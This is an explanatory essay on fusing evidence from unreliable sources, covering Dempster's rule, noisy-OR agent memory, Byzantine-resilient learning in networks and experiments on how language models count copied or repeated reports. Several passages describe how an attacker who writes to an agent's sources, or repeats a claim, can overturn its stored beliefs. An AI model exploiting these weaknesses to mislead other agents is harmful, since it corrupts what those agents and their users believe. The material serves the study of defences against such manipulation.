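Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the matter with an electrical circuit they call a Z-box. It models the milder version of the case, with a lamp for each of the three diseases and a branch for each doctor. The first branch sends 32.5 milliamps through the meningitis lamp and 3.6 through the tumour lamp. The second sends the same currents through the concussion and tumour lamps. With both branches on, the meningitis and concussion lamps each get 45% of the current and the tumour lamp gets 10%. They conclude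 that natural fusion contradicts Dempster's rule and agrees with averaging.

But the circuit doesn't show how to combine medical opinions. It averages because its designers wired it to add currents. A branch that sends no current through a lamp adds nothing to its light, whereas a doctor who gives a disease no mass has ruled it out. A comparison with coloured filters would have supported Dempster's rule, but it wouldn't show how to combine medical opinions either. If one filter passes 99% of red light, 1% of green and no blue, and a second passes 99% of blue, 1% of green and no red, only green light gets through both.

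### Proof and truth

Judea Pearl's criticism applies even when sources don't conflict. In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), he interprets belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which may differ greatly from the probability that the claim is true.

In Pearl's example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will guess which by tossing a coin, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is one half, but his belief in winning is 0, because neither heads nor tails proves that Peter will be right while the filling is unknown. If Paul learned the filling, this belief would rise to 0.5, whether it was ham or turkey. Someone who acted on belief in this sense might pay to learn the filling, although knowing it can't change the odds.

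Pearl suggests using masses only to describe evidence, then converting them to likelihoods. For each answer, the agent adds up the mass of every set that contains it, then multiplies these totals across sources and by the answer's prior probability. For the doctors discounted to 0.9, with all three diseases equally likely beforehand, this gives the tumour a probability of 0.057. Smets instead converts masses to probabilities by dividing each set's mass equally among its members, which gives 0.027. So the conversion can matter as much as the fusion rule.

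Pearl replied to comments on his paper in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*. He notes that Smets, a leading supporter of belief function theory, agreed that using Dempster's rule blindly could be very dangerous. He also complains that nobody had explained what an agent loses by converting masses to likelihoods.

It loses the difference between no evidence and balanced evidence. Before any report, an agent's whole mass is on "don't know". After the ten reports for MongoDB and ten for PostgreSQL, Dempster's rule gives each database 0.47 and leaves 0.06 undecided. In both cases, the likelihoods favour neither database. But an agent with no evidence should look for some, whereas one with twenty conflicting reports should probably find out why its sources disagree.

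### When the reports agree

If two sources support the same claim and nothing opposes it, there is no conflict. Each source leaves some mass on "don't know", and Dempster's rule multiplies these uncommitted shares:

fused belief = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the masses that the sources give to the claim after discounting. Shafer traces the formula to Bishop George Hooper, who used it in the seventeenth century to combine the testimony of witnesses. Computer scientists call it noisy-OR. Two reports with a mass of 0.2 each combine to give 0.36, and ten give 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89.

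That 0.89 is the probability that at least one of the ten sources is informative, in which case the claim must be true. It doesn't account for the claim's prior probability. Pearl shows that support of degree s multiplies the odds of a claim by 1/(1 − s). For s = 0.2, the factor is 1.25, or about 1 deciban. If the MongoDB claim starts at a probability of 0.1, ten such reports raise it only to 0.51.

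| Reports at 0.2 | Noisy-OR, no prior | Dempster's rule with a prior of 0.1 | Bayes' rule if an uninformative source flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The last two columns use the same prior and the same chance of 0.2 that each source is informative. They differ because discounting has no model of what an uninformative source would say. This gives the same result as assuming that such a source would always name MongoDB. That is a good assumption about an attacker, but it makes the agent slower to learn from sources that are merely ignorant.

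Haenni and Hartmann put all these calculations into one formula for yes-or-no claims. They describe each report by three numbers: x is the mass compatible with the claim, y is the mass compatible with its denial, and z is the mass on "don't know". The prior gets three such numbers too. Multiplying all the x values together gives X, and doing the same for y and z gives Y and Z. Then:

belief = (X − Z) ÷ (X + Y − Z)

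plausibility = X ÷ (X + Y − Z)

A report at 0.2 has x = 1, y = 0.8 and z = 0.8. Ten such reports with no prior give a belief of 0.89 and a plausibility of 1. A prior of 0.1 has x = 0.1, y = 0.9 and z = 0. Combining it with the ten reports makes Z equal 0, so belief and plausibility are both 0.51. A prior with z between 0 and 1 represents partial prior knowledge.

The "occasional liar" and the "perfect/randomizer" are special cases of this formula. So is a common computer test for prime numbers, which a prime always passes and a composite number passes at most a quarter of the time. After five passes, the version without a prior gives 1 − (1/4)⁵, or about 0.999. But if only one candidate in a thousand is prime and composites pass a quarter of the time, the probability that a candidate with five passes is prime is only about 0.51.

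The formula assumes that the sources are independent, so it would also give 0.89 for ten copies of one web page. The cautious rule, a variant of Dempster's, is meant to prevent this.

An agent can also remove a report from the fused belief. Pichon and colleagues describe how to reverse both discounting and fusion, provided the report left some mass on "don't know". If one of the ten reports at 0.2 proves to be a forgery, the agent divides the fused mass on "don't know", 0.107, by 0.8, and the belief falls from 0.89 to 0.87. The agent needs a record of the reliability it gave the forged report, but it doesn't need to reread the other nine.

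### Noisy-OR in an AI agent's memory

*Belief Memory* uses noisy-OR in a system called BeliefMem, which stores several candidate answers to a question, each with its own number. After each session, a language model extracts facts and rates how strongly the session supports each one. The system then updates its memory:

- It stores a new candidate with the model's rating but raises ratings below 0.7 to 0.7 and lowers those above 0.9 to 0.9.
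- If a later observation supports a stored candidate, the system combines the old number and the new rating by noisy-OR, with a maximum of 0.99.
- If an observation supports a rival candidate, the system cuts the old candidate's number to 0.25 and archives the earlier value.

When the agent needs a memory, the system looks for relevant, recent entries and shows the agent up to four candidates for each question, each with its number. These numbers needn't add up to 1, and the paper describes them as confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

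The system has no discounting step. The model's rating comes from the text of the session, so the update does not distinguish a trusted tool from an anonymous web page. Ten reports rated 0.2 would reach 0.96 instead of 0.89, because the first would enter at 0.7. The rule for contradictions favors a new claim even more. If the belief that the database is PostgreSQL has reached 0.99 after many confirmations and one page claims that it is MongoDB, PostgreSQL drops to 0.25 and MongoDB enters at 0.7 or more, even if the claim was worded tentatively. This suits facts that change, such as where a user lives, but it also lets one false report reverse a well-supported belief. The agent's main protection is that it still sees both candidates.

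BeliefMem performed well on ordinary tasks. On LoCoMo, a test of questions about long conversations, its answers scored 42.4 for word overlap with the correct ones when it used GPT-4o-mini. The best rival's published score was 41.0. With GPT-4o, the scores were 42.9 and 39.7. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent with BeliefMem completed 59.9% when its memory drew on 1,500 example runs. The best rival, ReadAgent, completed 54.0% with 3,000 examples, and an agent with no memory completed 22.4%. But with 1,000 or 2,000 examples, the agent with BeliefMem completed about 53%, slightly less than ReadAgent.

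The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. On ALFWorld, success fell from 59.9% to 51.8% when they hid the numbers from the agent but kept all the candidates, and to 28.7% when they kept only the most likely candidate. Most of the benefit on that test therefore seems to come from remembering the alternatives, and less from their numbers. The numbers mattered more on LoCoMo, where hiding them lowered the score from 42.4 to 28.5. Neither comparison tests noisy-OR against another way of calculating the numbers.

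A separate experiment compared noisy-OR with counting how often the evidence supported each candidate. On 211 LoCoMo questions, noisy-OR gave the correct candidate the highest final score in 88% of cases, while counting did not reliably settle on the right answer.

To test recovery from errors, the researchers chose 102 harmful false memories that ranked high in the agent's searches while the correct answer didn't appear. They then ran ten updates for each memory, drawing on five correct and five misleading observations. BeliefMem moved the correct answer above the false one nearly twice as often as a memory that stored a single conclusion, and needed 4.75 updates on average. However, an attacker who can write to the agent's sources could make more than half of the observations misleading.

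## A network with liars in it: the minimum rule and the speed of learning

An agent that can ask several others what they believe may reach the truth even if some of them lie. In *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning*, Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019) study a network in which each agent receives its own stream of signals about an unknown fact and tells its neighbours what it believes.

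The agents choose between several hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Each agent knows how likely its signals would be under each hypothesis, but the signals may not distinguish them all. One agent might tell PostgreSQL from MySQL but not from MongoDB, while another can rule out only MongoDB. They need each other to find the answer, and they exchange only beliefs, not signals. The same model fits a group of flying robots trying to recognise an object, or people forming opinions in a social network.

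### How fast signals rule out a falsehood

Some agents have better signals than others. Relative entropy measures how quickly an agent's own signals rule out a given false hypothesis:

speed = sum over all signals of P(signal if the truth holds) × ln(P(signal if the truth holds) ÷ P(signal if the falsehood holds))

This speed is the average weight of evidence that one signal provides against the falsehood, in natural logarithms instead of decibans. A source that is right 80% of the time adds 6 decibans when it is right and subtracts 6 when it is wrong, so it averages 3.6 decibans per report, which is a speed of 0.83. At a speed of 0.5, belief in the falsehood eventually shrinks by about 39% with each signal. At 0.1 it shrinks by about 10%, and at 0 the agent can't distinguish the two hypotheses from its own signals.

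### The smallest belief wins

Every agent keeps two sets of beliefs. It updates its private belief by Bayes' rule, using only its own signals. It also keeps a shared belief, which it sends to its neighbours. In each round, it calculates a new shared belief for each hypothesis in two steps:

1. Take the smallest of its new private belief, its own last shared belief and its neighbours' last shared beliefs.
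2. Divide the results by their total, so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an agent has nearly ruled out MySQL, and its only neighbour has nearly ruled out MongoDB.

| | PostgreSQL | MongoDB | MySQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's private belief | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Agent's last shared belief | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Neighbour's last shared belief | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Smallest | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
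| New shared belief | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Neither agent alone could have identified PostgreSQL. If both started with equal beliefs in all three databases and their signals are independent, Bayes' rule would also give 0.86. The minimum matches Bayes' rule here because each agent contributes evidence about a different rival, but it loses information when their knowledge overlaps. If two independent agents each give PostgreSQL 0.9 and MongoDB 0.1, the minimum leaves MongoDB at 0.1, whereas Bayes' rule would lower it to about 0.01.

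Low belief in a falsehood spreads because the other agents can't raise it. An informed agent's private belief in the falsehood falls towards zero whatever its neighbours think, which lowers its shared belief too. Its neighbours adopt the low number in the next round, their neighbours in the round after that, and so on through the network.

Low belief in the truth could spread the same way, for example after an agent receives a run of misleading signals. Mitra and colleagues prove that honest agents recover. Once every agent's belief in the truth is above some floor, it stays above that floor, because the smallest values never add up to more than 1, so dividing by their total can't lower any of them. Meanwhile, belief in each falsehood keeps falling, so the truth ends up with nearly all the belief.

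### Comparing the speeds

Their main theorem is that every agent eventually rejects a false hypothesis at least as fast as the best-informed agent could alone. It requires that for every pair of hypotheses, some agent can tell them apart, and that information can travel from any agent to any other, though the links may change over time.

Earlier rules averaged beliefs instead. Linear averaging takes the weighted average of the agents' beliefs, while log-linear averaging takes the weighted average of their logarithms and then rescales. If one agent assigns a falsehood probability 0.5 and another assigns it 0.0002, then with equal weights the linear average is about 0.25, the log-linear average is 0.01 before rescaling, and the minimum is 0.0002.

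Suppose three agents with equal influence have speeds of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 against the same falsehood. The last column shows roughly how many rounds it takes for the falsehood to go from even odds to a million to one against.

| Method | Long-run speed | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A slow agent alone | 0.1 | 138 |
| Linear averaging | At most 0.23 | At least 59 |
| Log-linear averaging | 0.23 | 59 |
| Minimum rule | At least 0.5 | 28 or fewer |
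| Central pooling of independent signals | 0.7 | 20 |

Log-linear averaging gives the average of the three speeds, so each uninformed agent who joins the network slows everyone down. Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues prove in *On the Arithmetic and Geometric Fusion of Beliefs for Distributed Inference* (2022) that in well-connected networks, linear averaging is even slower unless all the agents observe exactly the same data.

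The minimum rule can't match central pooling in this example. Rescaling never lowers a belief, so no shared belief can fall below the lowest belief that any agent started with or reached from its own signals. The long-run speed is therefore exactly 0.5, and the two slower agents' evidence doesn't increase it. A central computer that received all the signals would add their weights and reach a speed of 0.7.

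These are long-run speeds, and the theorem doesn't establish how soon they apply. Mitra and colleagues leave the early rounds for future work.

The minimum here applies to the belief in each hypothesis, whereas the cap on a single report's grade limits how far that report can move a belief. With the minimum, whoever doubts a hypothesis most decides for everyone. This speeds up the rejection of falsehoods but does not protect against a confident liar.

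### One liar's veto

A liar can use the same mechanism against the truth. If one neighbour reports a belief of exactly zero in the true hypothesis, the minimum is also zero. That zero then spreads to every agent, and no later evidence can remove it, just as one doctor's zero permanently ruled out a diagnosis under Dempster's rule.

A small positive number does less harm if it stays the same. A liar who always gives the truth one chance in a million would hold back the agent with a speed of 0.5 for about 28 rounds, and its slower neighbours for longer. But a liar who divides that number by ten every round can suppress the truth forever, because the number falls faster than the honest agents' belief in the falsehood.

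Kayaalp and colleagues point out that log-linear averaging also lets any agent veto a hypothesis by assigning it zero probability, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Linear averaging doesn't, so it can be more robust to attack, even though agents learn more slowly with it.

The veto can also happen by accident. *Distributed Inference with Sparse and Quantized Communication* (Mitra, Richards and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier simulation of a log-linear rule in which agents rounded their beliefs before sending them. The agents learned the truth when they used 12 bits for each hypothesis, but settled on a falsehood when they used 8. Mitra and colleagues avoid this by always rounding up and by using a finer scale as beliefs shrink. Agents that use the minimum rule can then learn the truth even if they send only one bit about each hypothesis at a time.

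### Dropping the extremes

To resist liars, Mitra and colleagues add a filter. Let f be the largest number of liars among any honest agent's neighbours. For each hypothesis, the agent sorts its neighbours' beliefs, drops the f highest and the f lowest, and takes the minimum of the remaining beliefs and its own private belief. It then rescales as before. An agent with fewer than 2f + 1 neighbours ignores them all and relies on its own signals.

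Suppose f is 1 and an agent has four neighbours, one of whom is lying about the truth.

| | Belief in the truth | Belief in the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Three honest neighbours | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Liar | 0.000001 | 0.999999 |
| Agent's private belief | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Smallest without the filter | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| Smallest with the filter | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The filter raises the agent's belief in the truth from about one in 100,000 to 0.75. A liar could get past the filter by sending a less extreme number, but that number would lie between the beliefs of two honest neighbours, which limits the damage.

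The method assumes very capable liars, which computer scientists call Byzantine agents. They know the truth and everything the honest agents send, they can coordinate, and they can tell different neighbours different things. The honest agents don't know who the liars are, but they need to know f.

The network also needs enough redundancy. For any two hypotheses and any group of agents who can't tell them apart, at least one member must have 2f + 1 neighbours outside the group. At most f of those neighbours are liars, so at least f + 1 are honest. Once the honest neighbours have learned to reject the false hypothesis, dropping the f lowest beliefs can't remove all of theirs, so the member can learn from them and pass the result on. Unless every agent can distinguish the two hypotheses alone, the condition requires at least 2f + 1 agents who can. A computer can check the condition in a reasonable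 time even for large networks.

The filter slows learning, because the lowest belief in a falsehood may come from the best-informed honest agent. The theorem now guarantees only the speed of the slowest honest agent whose signals can rule out the falsehood. If all three agents in the example are honest, that speed is 0.1. With f set to 1, each agent needs three neighbours but has only two, so they all ignore one another. The fast agent still learns at 0.5, but the others learn at 0.1. In a larger network, a slow agent would need at least two fast neighbours to benefit from either, since the filter might drop one of them.

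The guarantee also depends on the limit f being right. That assumption is realistic for a fixed set of sensors whose failure record engineers can study, but much less so for an agent that reads the open web, where an attacker can create any number of sources.

### What the simulations tested

In the first simulation by Mitra and colleagues, five agents chose between two hypotheses, and only one received useful signals, which allowed a learning speed of about 0.087. Under the minimum rule, an uninformed agent eventually learned at least that fast. Its speed approached a fifth of that under log-linear averaging and stayed at or below a fifth under linear averaging. With ten agents and still only one informed, learning was as fast as before under the minimum rule but even slower under the averaging rules.

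This setup suits the minimum rule, which has its greatest advantage when one agent knows much more than the rest. If all five agents had been equally well informed, their average speed would have equalled the best speed, and log-linear averaging would have been as fast as the minimum rule in the long run.

The second simulation had nine agents, three hypotheses and one liar. From round 20 onwards, the liar assigned a belief of 0.1 to the true hypothesis and 0.45 to each false one. Neither form of averaging recovered, whereas the filtered minimum rule let an honest agent find the truth. But the lie was too mild to defeat even the unfiltered minimum rule, since the honest agents' belief in the false hypotheses would eventually have fallen far below 0.1. The simulation therefore shows that averaging is vulnerable to a stubborn liar, but the evidence for how well the filter copes with an attempted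 veto comes from the proof.

### The earlier rule, and a speed that is too good

In *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, Su and Vaidya (2016) had already combined log-linear averaging with protection against liars. In their first method, an agent takes a set of its neighbours' messages, divides it into f + 1 groups and finds a point that lies within the range of every group. At least one group contains no liars, so the point is within the range of honest opinion. The agent has to repeat this for every set of a certain size, which takes a lot of computing. With 20 messages, three hypotheses and two possible liars, there are 167,960 sets in each round.

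Their second method takes much less computation. For each pair of hypotheses, the agent collects its neighbours' log-odds, drops the f highest and f lowest, averages the rest with its own and adds the evidence from its signals. Mitra and colleagues' rule is simpler still, and with ten hypotheses an agent keeps 20 numbers instead of 90. In the first version of their work, *A New Approach for Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Extensions to Byzantine-Resilience*, Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019) also note that their limit on the liars in each neighbourhood is more general than Su and Vaidya's limit on the whole network.

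Su and Vaidya's first method is nominally much faster than the minimum rule. When nobody lies, belief in a falsehood falls roughly as e^(−Ct²) after t rounds, where C is a constant, instead of e^(−Ct). But the method gets this speed by adding the evidence from all past signals again in every round. After ten rounds, the agent has counted its first signal ten times, and its ten signals have the weight of 55. For a lone agent with a learning speed of 0.1, ten typical signals should multiply the odds against a falsehood by about 2.7, but this method multiplies them by about 245. The agent ends up with the right answer, but it is much too confident along the way, which is a problem if it has to act before its beliefs settle.

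*Distributed Learning with Adversarial Agents Under Relaxed Network Condition* (2019) builds on the same approach and shows that agents can learn with fewer links if their observations meet an extra requirement.

### Faster averaging and fewer messages

More recent work suggests that agents don't need the strict minimum to learn quickly. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) analyses a family of averages that includes the linear, log-linear and harmonic. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, so it stays close to the smallest value. If agents gradually give less attention to their neighbours, but not too quickly, harmonic averaging has the same guaranteed learning speed as the minimum rule. With linear averaging and fading attention, the least informed agent limits how fast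 everyone learns.

The example is a committee of two engineers, two economists and two managers who assess a project. The engineers can rule out a technical failure at a speed of 0.339, the managers at 0.020 and the economists not at all, for an average of about 0.12. In 300 simulated runs of each scenario, doubt fell faster when the members switched to harmonic averaging at round 10, even though the switch gave them no extra evidence.

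All the committee members were honest. Oukaci and colleagues exclude rules that follow only the most extreme opinion, because one misguided neighbour could dominate. But harmonic averaging is only slightly safer. If an agent gives a tenth of its attention to a liar who assigns the truth a probability of one in a million, the harmonic mean for the truth can't exceed one in 100,000 before rescaling.

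Agents can also send fewer messages. In the 2020 paper on communication, an agent sends a neighbour its belief in a hypothesis only if that belief is well below the values they last sent each other. If the gaps between chances to send a message grow as 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the long-run speed of learning doesn't fall. If the gaps double each time, the guaranteed speed falls by a factor of four for every link between the agent and its informant, so a speed of 0.5 becomes 0.125 for a direct neighbour.

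### Finding the liars

The filter drops extreme beliefs without identifying who is lying, so it also discards good information from honest experts. Several researchers have tried to identify the liars instead. Shumovskaia, Kayaalp and Sayed (2024), in *Detection of Malicious Agents in Social Learning*, propose an algorithm that infers from the sequence of beliefs each agent shares which hypothesis that agent's signals really support. An agent whose beliefs point to a different hypothesis from everyone else's may be malicious.

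*Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems (extended version)* (2022) uses separate evidence about trust. Each agent receives noisy observations of whether a neighbour is legitimate, which average above one half for honest neighbours and below it for malicious ones. The aim is for every honest agent to learn which agents in the network to trust, including those it can't observe. Using separate evidence avoids distrusting a source merely for disagreeing, but the method works only if such observations are available.

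Some liars are harder to spot because they update and share their beliefs normally. The agents in *Deception in Social Learning* (2021) do this but deliberately misread their own signals.

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies attacks on the links between agents that learn by trial and error. It identifies two weaknesses in dropping extreme messages. Different agents may keep different messages, which upsets the balance of influence that averaging relies on, and false messages within the accepted range can still bias the result. The paper instead proposes that agents also relay their neighbours' messages, so each agent can compare versions of a message that arrived by different routes. This comparison is reliable only because the attacker can corrupt a limited number of those routes.

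## Several reports from one source: counting copies as evidence

Comparing messages that arrive by different routes helps an agent only if the routes are separate, and on the web the agent often can't tell whether they are. If it treats copies of one page as independent reports, it double-counts the evidence.

Bayes' rule doesn't require this mistake. The correct factor for a second report takes the first into account:

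factor for the second report = chance of it if the claim is true, given the first report ÷ chance of it if the claim is false, given the first report

A copy matches the first report whether the claim is true or false, so its factor is 1 and the odds don't change. The error comes from the shortcut of multiplying the factors each report would have on its own.

Dempster's rule overcounts in a similar way, because it multiplies the shares that different reports leave on "don't know". If one page copied another, they are a single source, and the copy shouldn't change that share. In *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies*, Denœux (2007) states the requirement that "no elementary item of evidence should be counted twice". Random samples that don't overlap meet this requirement, but the opinions of people with overlapping experiences don't.

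Under idempotent rules, hearing the same thing twice changes nothing. These rules don't count copies as extra evidence, but they make the opposite mistake by treating ten people who each checked the database as if only one had.

### Between a copy and a new observation

Many reports fall between copies and independent evidence. A source may look once and then give three reports of what it saw, with new errors in each. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built an artificial version of this case in which a program can calculate the exact answer.

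A hidden fact is either 0 or 1. Two sources each take one reading of it, then each sends three reports of its reading, any of which may be garbled. Each report has a 65% chance of being right, but the share of errors that comes from the readings varies. If the readings are perfect and all the errors arise in reporting, the reports are as good as independent observations. If all the errors come from the readings, a source's three reports are effectively copies. Dependence is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source.

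| Dependence | Chance the reading is right | Chance a report garbles it | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Belief from an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 |

Even mild dependence between a source's reports removes much of the value of repetition. At a dependence of 0.3, the second agreeing report adds about half as much as the first, and the third adds less than a fifth. If the reports split two to one, the dissenting report exactly cancels one of the other two, so the three together count as one report at any dependence below 1. An agent therefore needs to know the dependence only when a source's reports all agree.

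Shao and colleagues also calculated the average squared distance between the exact answer and the answers given by several simple rules. This distance is how much each rule would add to an agent's Brier score.

| Rule | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all six reports as independent | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count only each source's earliest report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
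| Count each source's majority view once | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Delete identical sentences, count the rest | 0.0343 | 0.0258 | 0.0233 | 0.0182 |

Counting each source once can be less accurate than counting every report, as it is here when dependence is weak. The majority rule also gives each source one vote, but it is much more accurate than keeping the earliest report, which may differ from the rest. Deleting identical sentences performs poorly because it depends on wording and not on origin. When all the reports used the same sentence, this rule removed real evidence, namely the agreement between the two sources. When every report was worded differently, it removed nothing.

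### Fusion for unknown dependence

An agent that doesn't know how the reports depend on each other can choose a rule that is safe in the worst case. Idempotent rules suit systems that can't trace where information came from, and *Idempotent conjunctive and disjunctive combination of belief functions by distance minimization* gives ad-hoc wireless networks as an example.

Denœux's cautious rule is an idempotent relative of Dempster's rule. It breaks each source's masses into simple pieces, each of which supports one set of answers and leaves a share w on "don't know". If two sources have pieces that support the same set, the rules differ as follows:

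- Dempster's rule: new w = w₁ × w₂
- Cautious rule: new w = the smaller of w₁ and w₂

The cautious rule keeps only the strongest support for each set, then combines the support for different sets in the usual way. Chebbah, Martin and Ben Yaghlane state the rule in the same form in *Combining partially independent belief functions* (2015).

Suppose ten pages name MongoDB and one names PostgreSQL, each with a mass of 0.2. Dempster's rule gives MongoDB 0.87 and PostgreSQL 0.03. The cautious rule, after rescaling, gives each of them 0.17. The cautious rule's result is right if the ten pages are copies, but if ten people checked separately, an agent using that rule ignores nine of them.

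The cautious rule can also behave strangely when a source supports overlapping sets. Suppose an agent assigns a mass of 0.3 to "PostgreSQL or MongoDB", 0.5 to "PostgreSQL or MySQL" and 0.2 to "don't know". Its belief in PostgreSQL alone is 0. Decomposing these masses requires a negative piece, which Philippe Smets interpreted as a "debt of belief" in PostgreSQL. If the agent applies the rule to a report that expresses only ignorance, taking the smaller w cancels the debt, and belief in PostgreSQL rises from 0 to 0.43. This can't happen when every report supports a single set, as in the web-page example.

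Chebbah and colleagues propose a compromise between the two kinds of fusion:

fused mass = independence × (mass under the unscaled form of Dempster's rule) + (1 − independence) × (mass under the cautious rule)

In one worked example, an answer gets 0.27 if the sources are fully dependent, 0.45 if fully independent, and 0.32 if independence is 0.3.

The hard part is estimating independence. The paper's method groups each source's past opinions and checks whether the two sources put the same cases together, such as the same patients under the same diagnosis. But two excellent doctors who never speak will also agree on most patients, so the method would underestimate their independence. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying, but an agent can identify them only where it knows the truth. In the paper's test, sources with randomly generated, unrelated opinions scored only 0.68 for independence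 on average.

Covariance intersection does a similar job for numerical estimates. Suppose two thermometers each have an error variance of 4. The average of their readings has a variance of 2 if their errors are independent, but still 4 if their errors are identical. The method assumes the worst and reports 4. Its formula is:

1 ÷ fused variance = k ÷ first variance + (1 − k) ÷ second variance

Here k is a weight between 0 and 1 that the agent chooses. The formula for independent estimates adds the two terms without weights.

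With only one quantity to estimate, the best k keeps only the more precise source. Gustafsson and Hendeby's *Safe Fusion* calls keeping one estimate and ignoring the other "a very conservative approach". Covariance intersection does better when the sources are precise about different things. Suppose one sensor locates an object with a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and another has the reverse. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives a variance of 1.8 in each direction. Treating the sensors as independent would give 0.9, which is too low if they share errors.

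*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) explains that covariance intersection never understates the uncertainty of the combined estimate, whatever the unknown correlation. This holds only if the input estimates don't understate their own uncertainty. *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* (Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues) proves that no method gives a tighter guarantee for two estimates with completely unknown correlation, although a better one may exist for three or more.

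### Telling a model to count each source once

Developers often deal with copies by adding an instruction to a language model's prompt. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to take each source and "use only its earliest original report and count it once". They tested it on 2,976 of their artificial cases, 744 at each level of dependence. The prompt gave the prior probability, the error rates, the dependence and the source of every report, which was enough to calculate the exact answer. Each model answered once without the instruction and once with it.

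| Model | Answers that matched the rule, of 744 (dependence 0) | Error without → with instruction (dependence 0) | Fall in error (dependence 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | 0.000 → 0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | 0.000 → 0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | 0.014 → 0.043 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | 0.079 → 0.065 | 0.003 |

Opus and Sol followed the rule perfectly and became less accurate. Without it, they had worked out the exact answer almost every time. At zero dependence, all six reports are separate evidence, and the rule made the models discard four of them. If the prior is even and all six reports say 1, the exact probability is 0.98, but the rule gives 0.78. If four reports say 1 but each source's earliest report says 0, the rule reverses the answer, from 0.78 to 0.22. Across all the cases at zero dependence, the loss in accuracy was about a third of a perfect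 reasoner's Brier score, which is 0.133.

Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. When the reports were effectively copies, it counted three of them as 2.9 independent reports instead of 1, and the instruction cut its error from 0.031 to 0.001. The instruction increased Haiku's error at dependence 0 and 0.3 and reduced it at 0.6 and 1, although Haiku followed the rule about equally well at both ends of the scale.

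Luna gained at zero dependence without following the rule. Its most common answer was simply the prior probability, as if there had been no reports, and 164 of its 165 matches came from cases where the rule also gave the prior. The instruction made it repeat the prior less often. Shao and colleagues split the error with the instruction into three parts:

error = error of the rule itself + average squared departure from the rule + a cross term

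The cross term is negative when the departures point towards the exact answer. Luna's figures were 0.044, 0.034 and −0.013, which sum to 0.065. Luna did better than before partly because its departures tended to point towards the exact answer.

Checking whether a model obeys the instruction is therefore a poor way to decide whether to keep it. A developer can instead collect questions with known answers, run them with and without the instruction, and compare the Brier scores. The better choice may differ between models. Two older open-weight models seldom matched the rule, but the instruction still improved Qwen2.5-32B's scores at every level of dependence. It worsened Gemma 3 27B's scores at zero dependence and improved them when dependence was high.

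A gentler prompt was less risky. It stated that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both over-counting and under-counting. Across the four main models and the four levels of dependence, the largest average loss from this prompt was 0.0002. The gains were also small, and for Haiku at full dependence the strict rule helped about ten times as much. Listing the reports by source instead of by arrival time had little effect on average.

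Real agents rarely know the dependence or the exact error rates. In a later, exploratory test, the researchers withheld some of these numbers and described the dependence in words. Opus and Sol came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in only 319 and 435 of 998 cases. Some of the misses were unavoidable because the prompt no longer contained enough information to calculate the answer. The models' near-perfect scores in the main test show that they can do the arithmetic, but an agent also has to find out which numbers to use.

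### Repetition against reputation

Language models also respond to the source of a claim, but repetition can outweigh the source's effect. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact about a fictional person, product or place. The two answers in each of the 7,440 pairs were equally plausible. The sources were also fictional, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned about a real newspaper. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and measured how much naming the sources shifted the probability of each answer.

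The models ranked government agencies highest, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also tended to rank newspapers higher if they had a larger circulation, and social media users higher if they had more followers.

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a social media claim that they presented in several ways. The results table gives the average shift in preference, in percentage points, compared with a single social media table.

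| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 |
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table, with two users named as its source | 6.2 |

Repetition by either the same user or a second one was enough to make the models prefer the social media claim. The same user repeating the same table adds no evidence, though a second user might. Yet the models reacted strongly to the repeated text and only weakly to the second name. They also preferred the repeated table when it had no source at all.

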